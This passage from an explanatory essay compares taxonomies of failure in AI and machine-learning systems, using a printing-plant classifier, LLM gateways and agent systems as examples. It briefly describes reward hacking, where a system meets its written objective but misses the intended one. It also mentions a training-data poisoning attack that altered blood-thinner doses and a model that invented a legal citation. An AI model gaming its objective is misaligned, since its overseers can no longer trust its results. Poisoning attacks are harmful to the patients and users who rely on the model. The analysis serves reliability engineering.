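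Pandey and Singh draw a border between layers only where the mechanism of failure, the owner of the code and the right repair all change. A worn sensor and a bug in the serving code differ in all three. But the code that converts the sensor's units may differ from the serving code only in who owns it. The rule therefore gives a clear border between data and pipeline at the sensor, but not in the software that handles its readings.

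### Sorting by intent

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 intentional failures (attacks) and 6 unintentional ones. The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, wanted software developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers to have a common vocabulary.

In a poisoning attack, someone plants false examples in the training data. In a study the team cites, poisoning 8% of the data for a model that sets doses of a blood thinner changed the dose by about 75% for half the patients. In *FAIR*'s terms, poisoning is a data fault and a denial-of-service attack is a cyber-physical one, but a security team would want to investigate both.

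The split is also useful to lawyers. For each of 11 attacks, Siva Kumar and colleagues noted whether the attacker breaks the usual technical limits on access. In 7 of them the attacker does not, and often just sends queries as any user could, so rules written for break-ins may not cover these attacks. Microsoft later required its engineers to assess such threats before releasing a machine-learning system.

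The unintentional half is too narrow for the printing plant because it covers only systems whose output is formally correct but unsafe, which leaves out a failed fog node or a bug in the code. Intent can also be hard to establish during an incident. Cloudflare's engineers, for example, mistook an internal error for an attack.

### Sorting by finer layers

Yu and colleagues use six layers: service, model, framework (libraries such as PyTorch), toolkit (lower-level software for programming and connecting chips), platform (software that allocates data and computers to jobs) and infrastructure. A compiler error would probably belong in the framework or toolkit layer. There is no data layer. Data faults appear under service, model and framework, so counting the failures caused by bad data would mean adding them up across those layers. Configuration faults also appear in three places.

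The six layers suit the survey's purpose of comparing reported failures with the faults that testing tools can inject. The table shows this comparison for four of the layers.

| Layer | Kinds of failure | Kinds that no listed tool can inject | Examples of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 9 | 2 | Defective code, wrong configuration |
| Model | 10 | 0 | None |
| Toolkit | 11 | 5 | Faults in the links between GPUs |
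| Platform | 11 | 6 | Wrong configuration, memory leaks, competition for GPUs |

Tools could imitate every kind of model failure in the table but fewer than half the kinds of platform failure. Changing a model's training settings is easy, but a memory leak or competition for GPUs is harder to imitate because it depends on what else is running. The table doesn't show how often each kind of failure occurs, and newer tools may have closed some gaps since 2024. A system that passes every available test may never have been tested with a wrong configuration, which caused about a quarter of the severe incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services.

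Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, use eleven layers, from hardware and power up to agents, which are programs that plan and act with some independence. They give monitoring and continuous learning separate layers, so missed alerts and harmful feedback loops each belong to a layer. They intend the list partly to measure awareness, or how well people in an organisation recognise the risks at each layer.

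The eleven-layer scheme is a good checklist for that purpose, but it is harder to use for sorting incidents because eleven layers have 55 possible pairs to confuse, while three layers have only 3. For example, if a GPU memory error corrupts a model's weights and no alarm goes off, the fault starts in the hardware layer, the wrong answers come from the model layer, and Lin and Zhang list "silent failure" under monitoring. Two engineers could therefore correctly file the same incident under different layers.

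### Sorting by how easily people notice

*Evaluation Blindness*, published in August 2026, sorts failures into six classes, most of them tied to a part of the system, and describes how and when each kind of failure comes to light. Its author labelled 36 public incidents.

| Class | Example | Public incidents | Silent | Median hours to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | A provider changes a model without notice | 4 | 50% | 120 |
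| Infrastructure | A server runs out of memory | 4 | 0% | 2 |
| Integration | A program retrieves outdated documents | 10 | 40% | 48 |
| Evaluation | A test set no longer resembles real use | 5 | 100% | 720 |
| Safety and compliance | A chatbot invents a legal citation | 13 | 62% | 72 |
| Operational | Nobody set up an alert | 0 | – | – |

This is more useful than the layer to someone deciding which monitors to buy. Error-rate alarms are enough to catch most infrastructure faults but are nearly useless for detecting a stale test set. The figures deserve little weight because some rows contain only four or five incidents, and the 100% for evaluation follows from how the author defined the class. The 0% for infrastructure is probably too low, since companies can only publish failures that somebody noticed.

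A second expert labelled 20 of the incidents separately and agreed on all 20, even the awkward ones. But this expert had written a paper that *Evaluation Blindness* builds on, and the sample is small. Two people who agree only 86% of the time would still agree on all 20 incidents about 5% of the time. In one type of awkward case, a model invents a court case and a lawyer submits it. The mechanism lies in the model and the harm in the legal consequence, and both experts classified the incident by the consequence. The class system therefore sorts incidents partly by origin and partly by result, as Zeng and colleagues' system does.

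Sorting failures by symptom alone would be worse. In Pandey and Singh's gateways, two unrelated faults produce the same "too many requests" error. One is a retry storm. In the other, a counter of active requests fails to go down after an error, so the gateway rejects requests as if it were full. The retrying programs need random delays and the counter needs a correction on the server, so an engineer who treated the two faults as one problem would fix at most one of them.

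### People and organisations

Apart from the attack on the network, none of *FAIR*'s hazards is something a person did or failed to do. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt failure mode and effects analysis to AI and add human, organisational and governance causes, such as weak control over changes, unclear rules about when to call for help, and automation bias (trusting an automated answer too readily).

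They describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed, yet the repair is wrong. Under *FAIR*, this would be a stale-data fault. The obvious remedy would be to refresh the documents, but the plant's technicians would still not check what the assistant tells them.

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its work, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and its governance. At least half of their 12 failure modes span more than one level, and they say that one cause can contribute at several. This overlap is realistic, but it means that failures can't be counted as if each belonged to a single level.

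Public evidence about human causes is thin. In Microsoft's severe incidents, operation errors were the smallest group of causes. *Evaluation Blindness* found no public incident for its operational class and instead uses six composite cases based on anonymised company experience. Post-mortems usually explain what broke, and an instruction that nobody wrote leaves little trace. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), the interaction between people and AI is among the least consistently recorded parts of entries in public incident collections. The paper also warns against mixing errors, harms and risks in one classification. The technician's wrong repair is an error, an injury that follows is a harm, and the chance of another such repair is a risk, so a total that combines all three would be meaningless.

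A fourth layer for people could end up containing the other three, because almost every fault can eventually be traced to a person. Somebody postponed cleaning the sensor, and somebody wrote the query that filled Cloudflare's feature file with duplicates. It works better to keep the three layers and add a second label that records the human decision behind each fault. The exception is when people are themselves a working part of the system, like the Waymo staff who answered the cars' requests. When their answers came late, a component of the system had failed, so a diagram of the system should include those staff.

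### The case for three layers, and the case against

Three layers are few enough to remember during an incident, and each has a different person to call and a different repair to try first. No rival classification lets a small plant decide what to do as quickly.

A short list is also practical to test. The 7,290 tasks in the printing experiment took about 30 days of computing, or 5 days on six computers. An experiment with one three-level hazard for each of Lin and Zhang's eleven layers would need

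3¹¹ = 177,147

combinations. With five tasks each, as in the printing experiment, that is about ten years of computing. Researchers could run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, but they would lose the ability to measure some interactions. Wang and colleagues could reuse the printing data for their regression because the list of hazards was short and fixed.

This advantage comes partly from which hazards the researchers chose to include. The seven hazards are fairly easy to imitate, and wrong configuration is not among them. Laboratory imitation can also leave out the difficult part of a listed hazard. Zeng and colleagues name memory leaks as one cause of fog node failure, but they imitated the failure by cutting the node off at once, whereas a leaking node would first have slowed down for hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* objects more generally that staged failures show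 what a system might do, not which failures recur in use.

The stronger objection is that some causes fit none of the three layers. The scheme leaves out objectives as well as people. Siva Kumar and colleagues list reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the goal its designers wrote down but misses the one they meant. A plant that rewards its classifier for accuracy alone risks the same failure through its choice of target, even if every sensor, program and computer works as designed.

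The three layers also leave out the boundaries between components, where faults can occur even if each component is sound, as in the document search that used two different embedding models. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) studied 13,602 documented faults in 40 agent systems. The two leading root causes were data in a form that the receiving software did not accept (28.0%) and changes in the outside software that a system depends on (21.9%). Developers recorded these faults, so the shares are weak evidence of how often users encounter them, but a scheme for agents is poor if it has no place for about half of the known faults.

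The three layers suit the system they were designed for, a classifier in a plant that owns its sensors, models and computers. They fit less well when several companies supply the parts, and badly when the system acts on people's behalf instead of labelling circuits.

### Which classification for which job

| Task | Suitable classification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a plant's predictions quickly | Three layers (Zeng and colleagues) | No people, objectives or boundaries |
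| Handle attacks and legal responsibility | Intentional or unintentional (Siva Kumar and colleagues) | Leaves out ordinary breakdowns |
| Plan fault-injection tests | Six layers (Yu and colleagues) | Splits data faults among layers |
| Check what an organisation may have overlooked | Eleven layers (Lin and Zhang) | Too many borders for sorting incidents |
| Choose monitors and alerts | Classes with detection times (*Evaluation Blindness*) | Few incidents behind the figures |
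| Trace faults in a gateway to language models | Layer plus loud or silent (Pandey and Singh) | Only five catalogued faults |
| Prevent repeat failures, especially with agents | Four levels with human causes (Pan and colleagues) | One failure often spans several levels |

An incident record can include several labels, so a plant need not choose only one. For the sheath gas sensor that drifted unnoticed for 30 days, the entry could read "data layer, unintentional, silent, one printer affected, cleaning postponed twice." The operator needs to know that the readings are wrong, and the manager that cleaning was postponed.
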